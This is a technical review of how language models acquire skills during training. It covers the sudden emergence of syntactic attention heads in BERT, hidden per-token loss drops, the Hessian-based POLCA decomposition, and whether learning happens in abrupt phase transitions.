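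With SAS suppressed, neither onset was clearly visible, and BLiMP accuracy stayed lower. The suppressed model's loss at step 300,000 was 1.76, almost the same as the baseline's at step 100,000, but its BLiMP score was 62%, compared with 74% for the baseline. Two models with nearly the same average loss can therefore score differently on a grammar test, though the size of this 12-point gap is uncertain because the standard errors are 5 points for the suppressed model and 2 for the baseline.

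Chen and colleagues' conclusion that SAS is necessary for complex grammar is a little strong, since the model still gets well over half of the pairs right without it. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

The model with only brief suppression had the lowest loss at step 100,000, by 0.02 nats. Its 3,000-step cut-off was chosen because it gave the lowest test loss at that point, so comparing the models on that loss favours this model. The advantage had gone by step 300,000.

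Longer suppression had a much larger effect. The suppressed model's loss had its own early break at about step 6,000, which the researchers attribute to an unknown *alternative strategy*. When they switched off the penalty well before this break, SAS appeared sooner than in the baseline and spiked higher. When they switched it off after the break, SAS never spiked, but the damage to the model was limited. Switching it off during the break produced the worst models on every measure. The same pattern held when every model got exactly 50,000 steps without the penalty, so shorter recovery time alone does not explain why the models released later were worse.

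### Abrupt steps under a smooth curve

To identify the alternative strategy, Chen and colleagues tested how well the model could predict a token from a short piece of text. They took a random segment of $n+1$ tokens from each of 1,000 documents, hid one token at random, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct token. In the segment "a b c d", for instance, the model might have to predict "b" from "a", "c" and "d". They averaged the results for each $n$ and repeated the test at successive checkpoints.

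In the suppressed model, performance on the longer segments began to climb at the early break in the loss, which was visible in the average. Performance on shorter segments then jumped, one length after another, from long to short, while the loss on ordinary validation text fell smoothly.

In the baseline, performance jumped at every segment length at about the time of the structure onset, when the average loss also fell steeply. The contrast is consistent with the average loss falling smoothly when the drops happen at different times. The paper presents the result as a hint that a smooth validation loss can conceal many phase transitions, and connects it with Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's conjecture that phase transitions are everywhere.

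They caution that the baseline's breaks came later in training, when the saved checkpoints were further apart, and may have followed one another too closely for the checkpoints to separate. This weakens the comparison between the two models more than it weakens the finding about the suppressed model, whose breaks were far enough apart to distinguish.

A bigger problem is that the test records a probability, which can rise suddenly even when the loss has been falling all along. The checks with continuous measures covered the attachment score and BLiMP, but not this test. Plotting the average loss on the segments would have avoided the problem.

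The segments also differ from the text behind the smooth curve. In the validation set, the model has up to 512 tokens of context, and nothing forces it to rely on three. A jump on three-word fragments need not mean that the loss on any validation token dropped. Long segments are more like training text than short ones, which might by itself explain why the model improved on them first. (That order is unusual. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes models whose early predictions first resemble plain word frequencies and then the statistics of word pairs.)

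The appendix gives direct evidence that a model's behaviour on some inputs can change abruptly while its average loss looks smooth. Showing a hidden drop, as defined earlier, would require tracking the loss on individual validation tokens over the same part of training.

### How much depends on the attention heads

The best evidence that SAS matters is that the capabilities onset always came after the structure onset, even when Chen and colleagues moved the structure onset earlier or later by changing when they applied the penalty. In the promoted model, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before the attachment score had levelled off, which suggests that SAS only has to reach some threshold. Each setting had only three seeds, but the onsets came in the same order across many settings, which makes coincidence less likely.

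It is less clear that attention to grammatical partners in particular matters. Related words are often neighbours, so a penalty on attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. In the suppressed model, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Losing local context could harm grammar and word prediction even if the heads had never tracked grammatical relations. Chen and colleagues accept that something closely associated with SAS could be responsible. A control that penalised attention between equally close but unrelated words would help separate the two explanations.

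A comparison of all 25 fully trained MultiBERTs seeds found no significant correlation between the attachment score, which measures SAS, and either the loss or accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The reported $R^2$ values of −2,821 and −317 do not measure correlation in the usual sense, because a least-squares line with an intercept can't have a negative $R^2$ on the data used to fit it. The scatter plots are better evidence, and they show no clear trend. This is weaker evidence against the importance of SAS than it may seem, because all 25 models had the same training recipe and probably all acquired the structure. Comparing them therefore reveals little about how a model without SAS would perform.

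*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found a related mismatch using probes, small classifiers trained to recover a sentence's parse from a model's internal state. The probes' performance did not explain the models' scores on grammar tests.

Researchers have also long disputed what attention weights show. Some have scrambled a model's attention weights without damaging its performance, and a large weight between two tokens doesn't guarantee that much information flows between them. Removing a head from a trained model may break it simply because the model has never had to work without that head. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training instead.

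Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tried a gentler intervention on a trained model, the smallest GPT-2, which has four heads that tend to attend from a verb to its subject. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The woman by the window is" and compared two continuations, "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. On their scale, 1 means the model behaves as if the woman were the only noun, and 0 as if the window were. The unmodified model averaged 0.94. When they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, the average fell to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject.

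They also compared the four heads with random sets of four other heads. Redirecting the other heads had the larger effect in 12% of resamples when measured on the two continuations, and in 3.5% when measured on the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary. Only the second result meets the usual 5% standard. They suggest that information about the subject also travels by other routes, or that the four heads are left over from an earlier stage of training when they mattered more. The second explanation would fit Chen and colleagues' account, but GPT-2 has no public training checkpoints on which to test it. The study is also small, with 48 sentences and one causal model.

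### Amount of data, and number of steps

In ordinary training, the number of updates grows with the amount of text, so a sudden drop in the loss could come when the model has had enough updates or when it has received enough different examples. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated these explanations. They trained a small four-layer BERT on fixed sets of between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences, with five seeds per set. They repeated each set many times, masking the same words on every pass.

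For each run, the researchers took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and computed a stricter attachment score, which requires a single head to handle all relations. The score was low for small datasets and rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes. With enough data, the score also jumped during training, at the same time as the loss dropped. Models trained on too little data overfitted early and showed no such drop. The four most common relations all appeared at about the same dataset size, so the model seems to acquire them together. Runs varied most between seeds near the dataset size at which syntactic attention structure (SAS) emerged.

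They explain the parallel between data and time with a simplified attention model that they can analyse exactly. Let $m$ be a head's alignment with some feature of the data, and let $C$ measure how strongly the loss rewards a small alignment. When fresh data keeps arriving, $m$ starts near zero and grows as

$$m(t) = m(0)\,e^{Ct}$$

so it takes a time proportional to $1/C$ to become noticeable. On a fixed dataset, a penalty of strength $\mu$ on large weights works against the reward. Zero alignment stops being the best solution once the number of sequences per dimension exceeds $\mu/C$. The same $C$ sets both thresholds, and a feature with a large $C$ needs less time as well as less data. The exact match holds only in a limit with a strong penalty and tiny starting weights.

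In this model the specialisation is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because the error curve has a kink at a definite amount of data. Catteau and colleagues think SAS in BERT is probably also a phase transition, but acknowledge that experiments on finite networks can't prove it. The dataset size at which SAS emerged also shifted with the learning rate.

A shortage of data is unlikely to explain why BERT-Base took 20,000 steps to acquire SAS. By then it had processed about 2.6 billion tokens, while the small BERT acquired SAS from fewer than 8 million tokens of distinct text. The models and the scores differ, but a more than 300-fold difference in tokens suggests that optimisation caused the delay.

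Sudden drops after a plateau can also occur when the training data isn't language. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) trained BERT to fill in the missing entries of numerical tables with a simple pattern. The loss stayed on a plateau for many steps, then fell sharply as the model switched to a different method.

### Grammar in causal models

The same order seems to hold in models that predict text from left to right. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tracked the attachment score across checkpoints of Pythia and of several GPT-2 models they trained. Sudden rises in the score preceded improvements on BLiMP. They dated each rise to the first checkpoint where the score exceeded a fixed threshold. This makes the date less sensitive to noise, but the method would also assign a date to a gradual rise.

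Language models also learn grammar early compared with other linguistic skills. *CxMP* (2026) tested checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on BLiMP and on a new test of what grammatical constructions mean. Performance on BLiMP matured relatively early in training, while performance on the new test took much longer to develop.

Both studies rely on average scores, which may combine two ways of getting a pair right. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) separated them in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. For each BLiMP pair, they searched the training text for the critical phrase, which is the shortest stretch that contains both the grammatical contrast and the context needed to judge it.

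For all five grammatical phenomena analysed, accuracy reached 80% earlier on pairs whose critical phrase occurred word for word in the training text than on the other pairs. Randomly splitting the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such a long lag. Attention from the critical word to its context increased mainly in a few heads.

One explanation is that the models first learned particular phrases and only later a rule that covered new ones. But phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which are easier to predict for other reasons. The random splits don't control for that. The search also covered all 2,000 steps, so a model may have reached 80% on some pairs before it had trained on their phrases.

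## Tokens that depend on several skills

To predict "nests" in "The bird builds ugly nests", a model can use both the verb and the adjective. If it learns to use them at different times, the loss on "nests" would fall in two steps. When many skills contribute to a prediction, even the learning curve of a single token instance can look smooth and hide the separate drops. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA for this case. It splits the loss on each token among directions in weight space.

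### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

Michaud and colleagues call a token *monogenic* if a model's performance on it depends on one skill, and *polygenic* if it depends on several. They borrowed the terms from genetics, where a monogenic trait such as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene and a polygenic trait depends on many.

The next number in a numbered list is probably close to monogenic, because a model only has to add one to the last number to predict it. When Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by gradient, one group consisted of these next numbers. The numbers differed from each other, so the group reflected a shared skill rather than a shared token.

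A digit in the answer to a sum is polygenic. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the tens digit is 0 + 2 plus the 1 carried from 7 + 6. A model that knows no arithmetic might give all ten digits the same probability, for a loss of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. If it learns to add the column but can't tell whether there is a carry, it will split its probability between 2 and 3, and the loss will be about 0.69. Once it learns to carry, the loss approaches zero. The curve for this digit has two drops, one of 1.6 nats and one of 0.7. Here the model has to learn to add the column first, because detecting the carry doesn't help it predict the digit until it can.

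Tokens can be polygenic to different degrees, since some predictions use two skills and others may use hundreds. The distinction between monogenic and polygenic tokens also assumes, as the quantization model does, that models learn discrete skills. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may learn something quite different from smaller ones, rather than adding to the same skills.

### Single tokens across model sizes

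To see which kind of token is more common, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about ten million tokens of held-out text and plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but more often it fell at several, which suggested to them that most tokens are polygenic. They based this on inspecting many curves and give no proportions.

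The distribution of losses also suggests that tokens depend on several skills. In the parity task, each subtask is either solved or not, so the losses cluster around two values. The losses of the Pythia models don't have two peaks. Values near zero are the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats) contribute most of the average loss. A mixture of highly polygenic tokens, which depend on many skills, would produce this distribution, but so would gradual learning with no discrete skills.

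These curves have model size on the horizontal axis, not training time, and each point is a separate model at the end of training. If the loss on a token is high for one model and low for the next larger one, the larger model may have learned the token suddenly or gradually. Each model is also on average 2.6 times as large as the one before, so any improvement between two sizes looks like a single drop.

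Noise could produce a similar picture, because there was only one model of each size. Michaud and colleagues warn that some sharp drops may be accidents of a particular run, and suggest training several seeds at each size to see whether the mean loss falls smoothly. The risk is greatest for the most striking examples, because among ten million tokens, a noise pattern with a one-in-a-million chance will turn up about ten times. Wang and colleagues have since shown example tokens whose losses fell at similar times in three runs, but they compared losses over training steps, which doesn't settle the question for model size.

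Even a genuine single drop in a token's loss doesn't prove that the token is monogenic, meaning that it depends on only one skill. If models acquire two skills at nearly the same size or training step, the two skills together produce one drop.

### How several drops make one smooth curve

Suppose that each skill $j$ lowers the loss on a token along its own sigmoid. If the contributions simply add up, the loss is

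$$\ell(a) = \ell_{\text{end}} + \sum_j \Delta_j\,\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda_j(a-\tau_j))\big]$$

The average loss is smooth because it sums over many tokens. The loss on a token that depends on several skills is the same kind of sum, taken over those skills. The shape of its curve depends on how far apart the drops are compared with their width $W$, the time a drop takes to go from 10% to 90% complete.

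Take a long series of equal drops. If they are $2W$ apart, the loss falls about ten times as fast in the middle of a drop as it does midway between two drops, and the curve looks like a staircase. If they are $W$ apart, the speed varies by only about 20% either way, which would be hard to see in noisy data. At a spacing of $W/2$ it varies by less than 1%. (Wang and colleagues fit a single sigmoid to each token instance, which would describe any of these series as one broad drop.)

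A smooth loss curve for a single token doesn't rule out sudden learning, but it isn't evidence of hidden drops either. Detecting them requires another measurement that separates the contributions of the different skills.

### Splitting a loss by direction

If a model has nine million parameters, their values are a point in a space with nine million dimensions, and training moves this point along a path. A *direction* $b$ in this space is a way of changing all the parameters in fixed proportions. Kangaslahti and colleagues assume that each skill depends on movement in its own direction. When the model acquires a skill, the improvement due to movement in that skill's direction should speed up on every token that depends on the skill, whatever other skills the token depends on. Their workshop paper *Loss in the Crowd* (2024) first described the method and tested it on arithmetic. They later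 added an English model.

They choose the directions with the help of the *Hessian*. The gradient gives the slope of the loss in each direction, and the Hessian records how fast those slopes change as the parameters move, which is the loss's curvature. Suppose that a model has only two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and its loss is $50u^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$. The loss is then a narrow valley. Its slope changes by 100 for each unit of movement across the valley, along $u$, and by 1 for each unit of movement along the floor. The Hessian of this loss is the table

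$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian's eigenvectors are the two directions $u$ and $v$, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures 100 and 1. The top eigenvector is the direction with the highest curvature, here $u$. For nine million parameters, the Hessian would have 81 trillion entries, so the program never writes it out. It only computes the Hessian's product with one vector at a time, which is enough to find the top eigenvectors.

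Kangaslahti and colleagues take checkpoints at regular intervals during training. At each one, they find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, considering only directions at right angles to those already on their list, and add it to the list. They expect sharply curved directions to be interpretable because each may correspond to a decision boundary. But training can also move back and forth along a sharply curved direction without making progress, so they later discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run.

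The method then works out how much each direction contributed to the change in one token's loss. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters at checkpoint $t$. The contribution of direction $b$ to the change in the loss on token $x$ between two checkpoints is approximately

$$c_b(x,t) = \big\langle b, \nabla \ell(x;\theta_t)\big\rangle \,\big\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\big\rangle$$

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss in direction $b$, and the second is the distance the parameters moved in that direction. If the slope is −2 nats per unit and the parameters moved 0.1 units, the contribution is −0.2 nats. Because the slope changes along the way, POLCA adds a correction for curvature. Calculating the curvature separately for every token would take too long, so POLCA scales the curvature of the average loss to fit each token. The correction makes little difference to the results.

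Adding up the contributions from the start of training gives the *projected loss*:

$$L_b(x,t) = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} c_b(x,i)$$

The projected loss along $b$ starts at zero and becomes negative if movement along $b$ has lowered the loss on the token. If the directions covered the whole space and the checkpoints were close together, the projected losses would add up to the actual change in the token's loss. POLCA uses a few dozen directions out of millions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report how much of the change these capture.

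Finally, the clustering program HDBSCAN groups tokens whose projected losses have similar curves and leaves tokens with unusual curves ungrouped. It runs separately for each direction, after the removal of tokens on which movement in that direction raised the loss. A token can therefore belong to different clusters along different directions, which is how the method allows for polygenic tokens.

### Carrying in three-digit addition

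Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on the addition task described earlier, whose skills they knew. The model was a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters. They followed 5,000 answer digits from 1,250 sums and added a direction every 200 steps until they had 50. Each answer digit has a position, from thousands to ones, and either receives a carry or doesn't.

The ordinary per-token losses formed two clusters, which mostly reflected the position of the digit. Neither separated digits with a carry from digits without one. Some of the POLCA clusters did. The table gives the *purity* of the best cluster for each method, which is the share of its digits that receive a carry, and the share of all clustered carry digits that this cluster contains. The last column gives the share of clusters that passed the test for hidden drops described earlier:

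| Curves used for clustering | Purity of best cluster | Carry digits it contains | Clusters with hidden drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 77% | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss between checkpoints | 0.524 | 96% | 0% |
| Contributions of 50 single parameters | 0.792 | 77% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 66% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 70% | 30.4% |
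| POLCA | 0.973 | 74% | 35.5% |

(The purity figures leave out clusters dominated by carries into the thousands place, where the answer is always 0 or 1 and nearly every method does well.)

If the numbers are drawn evenly, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so a purity of 0.514 is close to chance. The ordinary loss might miss the distinction because digits without a carry depend on the same skill as digits with one. To predict with confidence that the hundreds digit of 1433 is 4 and not 5, a model has to detect that the tens column doesn't carry. When it learns to do this, the loss should fall on both kinds of digit at once, and the loss curves with and without a carry do look much alike.

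The comparison between 0.514 and 0.973 favours POLCA in one respect, because 0.514 is the better of two clusters, while 0.973 is the best of all the clusters along up to 50 directions. The same number of random directions reached 0.902, so most of the gain in purity doesn't depend on the Hessian. Luck is unlikely to explain the 0.902, because each cluster had at least 150 tokens, and a random group of 150 tens and hundreds digits would have to be more than ten standard deviations above average to reach a purity of 0.9. The slopes of the per-token losses evidently contain information about carrying that shows up in almost any direction.

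Removing tokens before clustering may also contribute. Suppose moving in some direction makes the model add an extra 1 more often. The loss then falls on digits with a carry and rises on digits without one, and the filter removes most of the digits without a carry before clustering. The ordinary losses had no equivalent filter.

Purity measures whether tokens with a common skill end up in the same cluster, not when or how fast the model learned that skill. Random directions produced a cluster that was 90% pure, but hardly any hidden drops. The evidence for sudden learning therefore comes from the last column of the table. The 0% for ordinary losses in that column is based on only two clusters, so comparing it with 35.5% gives weak evidence.

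### Grammatical clusters in Wikipedia text

For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of Wikipedia. They followed 12,600 validation tokens, with a checkpoint every 200 steps, and computed 30 directions. (They say that they added one direction every 750 steps, but the run had only 14,000 steps, enough for 18 or 19.)

The researchers discarded four directions because the average loss had risen along them. In 22 of the other 26, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical label. A program found the labels by tagging each token and the three before it with parts of speech, such as noun or punctuation. It then looked for a position where one or two tags accounted for at least 70% of the cluster. The researchers refined these labels by hand, using the most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest the centre of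 the cluster.

One direction had a cluster of words such as "from" after the first clause of a sentence, another had a cluster of commas after parenthetical phrases, and a third had a cluster of repeated line breaks. Another direction had one cluster of appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and one of similar phrases after a comma that were not appositives, such as items in a list. When the projected loss of one of these two clusters rose, the other's tended to fall.

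Clusters of the ordinary losses were much less informative. The two clusters, one of padding symbols (filler at the end of short texts) and one of tokens that continue a noun, showed sudden drops only very early in training. The projected losses changed suddenly at various times, often while the ordinary losses of the same clusters were falling smoothly.

The labels are weaker evidence than the carry results because nobody knows in advance which skills an English model should learn. A label can sound like a skill when the cluster mainly reflects a frequent token, and clusters of repeated line breaks appeared along several directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues report no comparison with random directions for English, so it is unclear how many of the 22 would have had a simple label anyway. But their tags cover only four tokens and would miss any skill that depends on meaning or more distant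 text, so the method may have found skills that the labels can't describe.

The changes in the published plots were also small. Along the directions shown, the projected losses fell by roughly 0.1 to 1 nat, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens started at around 10 nats. A fall of 0.1 nats raises the probability of the correct token by about a tenth, such as from 20% to 22%.

### A drop along one direction may not be a drop in the loss

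A projected loss measures only the change in loss from movement along one direction, and movement along other directions can cancel that change. If movement along one direction lowers the loss on a token by 0.5 nats while movement along others raises it by 0.5, the projected loss drops but the model's prediction is no better. This may have happened on a large scale in the addition model. The plotted curves for its second direction fall to about −4 nats, although a model that guesses among ten digits starts with a loss of only 2.3. Either movement in other directions raised the loss on those digits, or the approximation was far off.

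A projected loss can also change abruptly while the loss itself falls smoothly. Suppose that a model's loss falls at a constant rate throughout training, but at step 5,000 its path through weight space turns from direction $b_1$ to direction $b_2$. The projected loss along $b_2$ is flat for 5,000 steps and then starts to fall. If the path turns again later, the curve flattens out, and the result looks like a sudden drop. The turn is real and might mark the start of a new skill, but the model was improving just as fast before it.

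The comparison with random directions, 3.1% against 35.5%, doesn't rule this out. Averaged over many random directions, the projected loss is a scaled-down copy of the change in the ordinary loss, apart from a small correction for curvature. No cluster of ordinary losses had a hidden drop, so we would expect few along random directions too. A more informative control would apply POLCA, with directions from the Hessian, to a model known to learn gradually, and count the hidden drops the test detects.

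Another result suggests that the choice of directions matters more than the loss does. Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the clustering with the squared slope of each token's loss along the same directions, a quantity related to Fisher information. It doesn't depend on how far the parameters moved, so it doesn't measure a change in loss. Yet 28.4% of the resulting clusters passed the test for hidden drops, nearly as many as with POLCA. They think the high share is mostly due to how they built the set of directions. If so, much of what the test detects may be changes in the slopes.

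An intervention would be more convincing. Researchers could take a model from just after a drop, move its parameters back along $b$ to where they were before the drop, and check whether the loss rises only on the tokens in that cluster. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not report such a test. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used interventions on a related problem. Before the loss on the task began to fall, the models had already learned internal features that represented intermediate steps of a computation. Removing individual features showed that the models needed them for the task. So a model can make internal progress before its loss reflects it, although in these tasks the loss itself later dropped abruptly.

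The experiments with POLCA are also small. Kangaslahti and colleagues report no repeated runs with other seeds, so it is unknown whether the same drops would happen at the same steps. Analysing the Hessian would take much more compute for larger models, which would probably also have fewer checkpoints. A single direction may also mix several skills, and Kangaslahti and colleagues leave open which set of directions is best.

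### Splitting a test by sentence type

Hidden changes are easier to interpret when they appear in the model's output. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, divided a grammar test into conditions chosen in advance. They tested whether Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Some sentences were simple, such as "The athlete knows". Others had a second noun before the verb, as in "The athletes near the bike know". This noun is called an attractor because people and models sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake.

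At first, the models predicted "is" rather than "are" almost everywhere, because "is" is more common. They were right on nearly all singular subjects and wrong on nearly all plural ones. Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to predict the form that matched the nearest noun. Accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects, except when a singular noun came between the subject and the verb, and fell sharply on singular subjects when a plural noun came between them. After that, accuracy improved in all conditions.

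An idealised version with six conditions, two without an attractor and four with one, shows how much the average can hide. A model that always chooses "is" gets the three singular conditions right and scores 50%. A model that always follows the nearest noun gets four conditions right and scores 67%. If a model switches from the first rule to the second, its accuracy rises by 100 percentage points in two conditions and falls by 100 in another, but its average rises by only 17.

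The verb in such a sentence is a polygenic token that one skill can temporarily make harder to predict. Matching the verb to the nearest noun helps in most sentences, but it makes "are" less likely after "The athletes near the bike" until the model learns to find the real subject. POLCA could miss part of this pattern because it would remove a token from a direction's clusters if movement in that direction raised the token's loss overall.

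Michaelov and Arnett regard their results as support for hidden breakthroughs. Accuracy measures ability more directly than a projected loss does, but it has a threshold and could jump even if the preference for "is" weakened steadily. The average wasn't flat either, since it began to rise between steps 256 and 512, quite quickly in the larger models. The only checkpoints in this window are at steps 128, 256 and 512, too few to tell how abrupt each change was.

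Their explanation does account for a difference between verbs. The models' vocabulary has a single token for "admire" but splits "admires" into two. To predict the second part of "admires" from the noun, a model has to look back two tokens instead of one. Chang and colleagues had found that models learn to use longer contexts later in training, and the shift towards the nearest noun generally came later for verbs that are split this way.

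## How common sudden drops are in ordinary text

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) predicted in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that models generally acquire abilities in abrupt steps, and that the average loss looks smooth because it combines many of them. Their evidence came from toy tasks. For ordinary text, the most extensive evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on individual token instances and found drops throughout training. These fits don't establish how many tokens have sudden drops, because an S-shaped curve also fits many gradual declines.

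### The conjecture and what would test it

Nanda and Lieberum call an abrupt step a phase change. In the ideal case the loss is flat, drops quickly and is flat again, but they deliberately keep the definition loose and also count other striking departures from a steadily flattening curve. In one of their tasks, a small transformer reads a list of numbers, exactly one of which is 10 or more, and has to repeat that number at the end. The transformer needs a separate rule for each of the ten large numbers, and each rule produced its own phase change.

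They expect phase changes wherever a circuit has parts that are useful only together. A previous-token head barely lowers the loss without an induction head, and vice versa. While both are weak, improving either one has little effect on the loss, so training changes them slowly. As one improves, the other becomes more useful, and both improve faster. They acknowledge that extending this from toy tasks to large models is speculation. Nam and colleagues' model of the parity task has the same feedback.

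The conjecture is about circuits, not tokens, which makes it hard to test with losses alone. Gradual token curves would not refute it, because the loss on a polygenic token can fall smoothly even if every circuit behind it formed abruptly. It is easier to test the narrower claim that the loss on most token instances falls mainly within a short window.

To test the narrower claim, researchers would have to follow a random sample of token instances and show that a sudden drop describes their curves better than a gradual decline does. The sample must be random because a search through a million curves will find some good examples even if they are rare. "Common" could also mean either the share of tokens whose loss drops suddenly or the share of the total improvement that comes from those drops. If the loss on 10% of tokens drops suddenly by 3 nats and the loss on the rest drifts down by 0.1,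 the sudden drops account for 77% of the fall in the average.

### Curves that recur from run to run

Chang and colleagues had already followed a million token instances through five training runs of a model with 124 million parameters. Each run had its own seed and data order. They report that the loss on individual tokens often rises or falls suddenly and that these changes tend to recur across runs, but they don't count the changes.

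They measured the agreement by comparing whole curves. The curve for a token instance in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other token instances. Part of this agreement reflects only the level of the loss, because a curve that ends near 1 nat is far from one that ends near 8, whatever their shapes. Final losses had a correlation of 0.98 between runs. The correlation for the *age of acquisition*, their version of the learning time, was lower but still high at 0.84, so the timing depends mostly on the text and the kind of model.

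The loss on some tokens changes at the same point in every run. Each run shuffled the data differently, so Chang and colleagues conclude that the text in one particular batch can't explain the timing, and that the state of the model or its optimiser must have changed since the start of training. They argue that some predictions become learnable only after the model has learned other things. A learning-rate schedule shared by all the runs could also explain why some of the changes coincide.

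Many of the changes are rises in the loss. Chang and colleagues added up all the increases along each token's curve and called the total its forgettability. Of the 269 token instances with very high forgettability but a very low final loss, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 1.7 nats from which the model later recovered. Earlier work had fitted sigmoids to the average loss over all occurrences of a word, but a sigmoid can't describe a curve with peaks and dips. For single token instances, Chang and colleagues instead used a flexible curve made of 25 smoothed segments on a logarithmic step axis.

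That choice limits how sudden a drop their results can show. If the segments divide the axis evenly from step 100 to step 1,000,000, the step count grows by about 45% within each one. Around step 500,000, the fitted curve looks nearly the same whether a change took 20,000 steps or 200,000.

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues studied larger models, with up to 175 billion parameters, in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022). They sorted token predictions by whether their perplexity, the exponential of the loss, stagnated, rose or fell during training. These categories don't distinguish sudden drops from gradual ones. Models of different sizes made similar predictions once they had reached the same overall perplexity, and they learned the same things in the same order. This suggests that the order of learning found in a small model carries over to a larger one, at least up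 to the average loss that the small model reaches.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) state a similar conclusion in their title, *Language Model Behavioral Phases Are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. Wang and colleagues cite the paper as further evidence on token-level learning, but such phases could still be gradual.

### One sigmoid for every token

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including books, papers, mathematics and code. At each checkpoint they measured its loss on a fixed validation set drawn from the same mixture. They fitted a sigmoid to the loss on each token instance to find when the model learned it and how large and sharp the drop was.

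The learning times were spread over the whole run and roughly followed a power law, with many early ones and a long tail of late ones. To compare the shapes of the drops, the researchers divided the tokens into 40 groups by learning time. They centred each token's pulse (the slope of its fitted curve) on its learning time and averaged the pulses in each group, and the averages looked much alike.

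If the drops that Wang and colleagues report really have the same shape at every stage, late drops take no more steps than early ones, so the later a drop comes, the more abrupt it is relative to the training before it. In Nam and colleagues' model of the parity task, by contrast, late learning is slow, because a skill that appears ten times later also takes ten times as long to learn.

But the comparison uses averages, which can be similar across groups even when the individual pulses differ. The same limitation applies to their comparison of seven kinds of text, such as web pages, mathematics and code. The average pulse for each kind had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average, where 1 means an identical shape. But cosine similarity can be high even for pulses with clearly different shapes. Two sigmoid pulses have a similarity of 0.91 when one is twice as wide as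 the other.

The typical drop was small, with a median of 0.815 nats, which raises the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 2.3. An untrained model has a loss of more than 10 nats, so for most tokens the fitted drop is probably a small part of the total fall. Much of the rest presumably comes early in training, when the model learns which tokens are common.

The researchers repeated the analysis, varying first the amount of training data and then the model size. They trained a model with 290 million parameters 50 times, on between 1 and 35 billion tokens, and then trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The distribution of learning times had a heavy tail in both cases. But a "learning time" here is an amount of data or a model size, so a steep fall in the loss doesn't show how fast any single model learned the token.

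### Why late learning times might follow a power law

Wang and colleagues sketch an explanation for the heavy tail. Language has patterns at many levels, from common word pairs to rare constructions that combine many simpler patterns. They suppose that each level has $r$ times as many patterns as the one below it, and that each pattern appears $1/q$ times as often and takes $s$ times as long to learn.

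Their sketch passes directly from the number of patterns to the learning times of tokens, but it needs one more step. The number of patterns grows from level to level, whereas the number of tokens learned at each stage shrinks. What matters is how many tokens depend on each level. At level $j$ this is proportional to the number of patterns times their frequency, or $(r/q)^j$, which shrinks if $q$ is larger than $r$. Patterns at level $j$ take a time proportional to $s^j$, so the share of tokens with a learning time $T$ later than step $a$ is

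$$\Pr(T > a) \propto a^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln(q/r)}{\ln s}$$

If each level has twice as many patterns as the one before, and each pattern is a third as frequent and takes four times as long to learn, $\alpha$ is about 0.29. If the drops are short and similar in size, the average loss approaches its floor with the same exponent. As in the quantization model, the answer depends on assumed properties of language that nobody has measured directly. Wang and colleagues measured the learning times but not $r$, $q$ or $s$.

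They did test whether the mix of difficulties shapes the average curve, by training an eight-layer transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions, a task in which they could set the mix. The answers ran from 0 to 22, so before learning, the model could only guess, for a loss of about $\ln 23$, or 3.1 nats. It learned the short expressions first, which were the easiest. When all ten lengths were equally common in training, the average loss fell in nearly a straight line and didn't follow a power law, although the losses on single answers still dropped in short windows.

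In a follow-up, they trained the same model with more of the examples it was about to learn. The losses on validation examples then dropped earlier but no more steeply. Similar reweighting of ordinary text made validation loss fall 11% faster, so learning times have some practical use even if many of the underlying curves are gradual.

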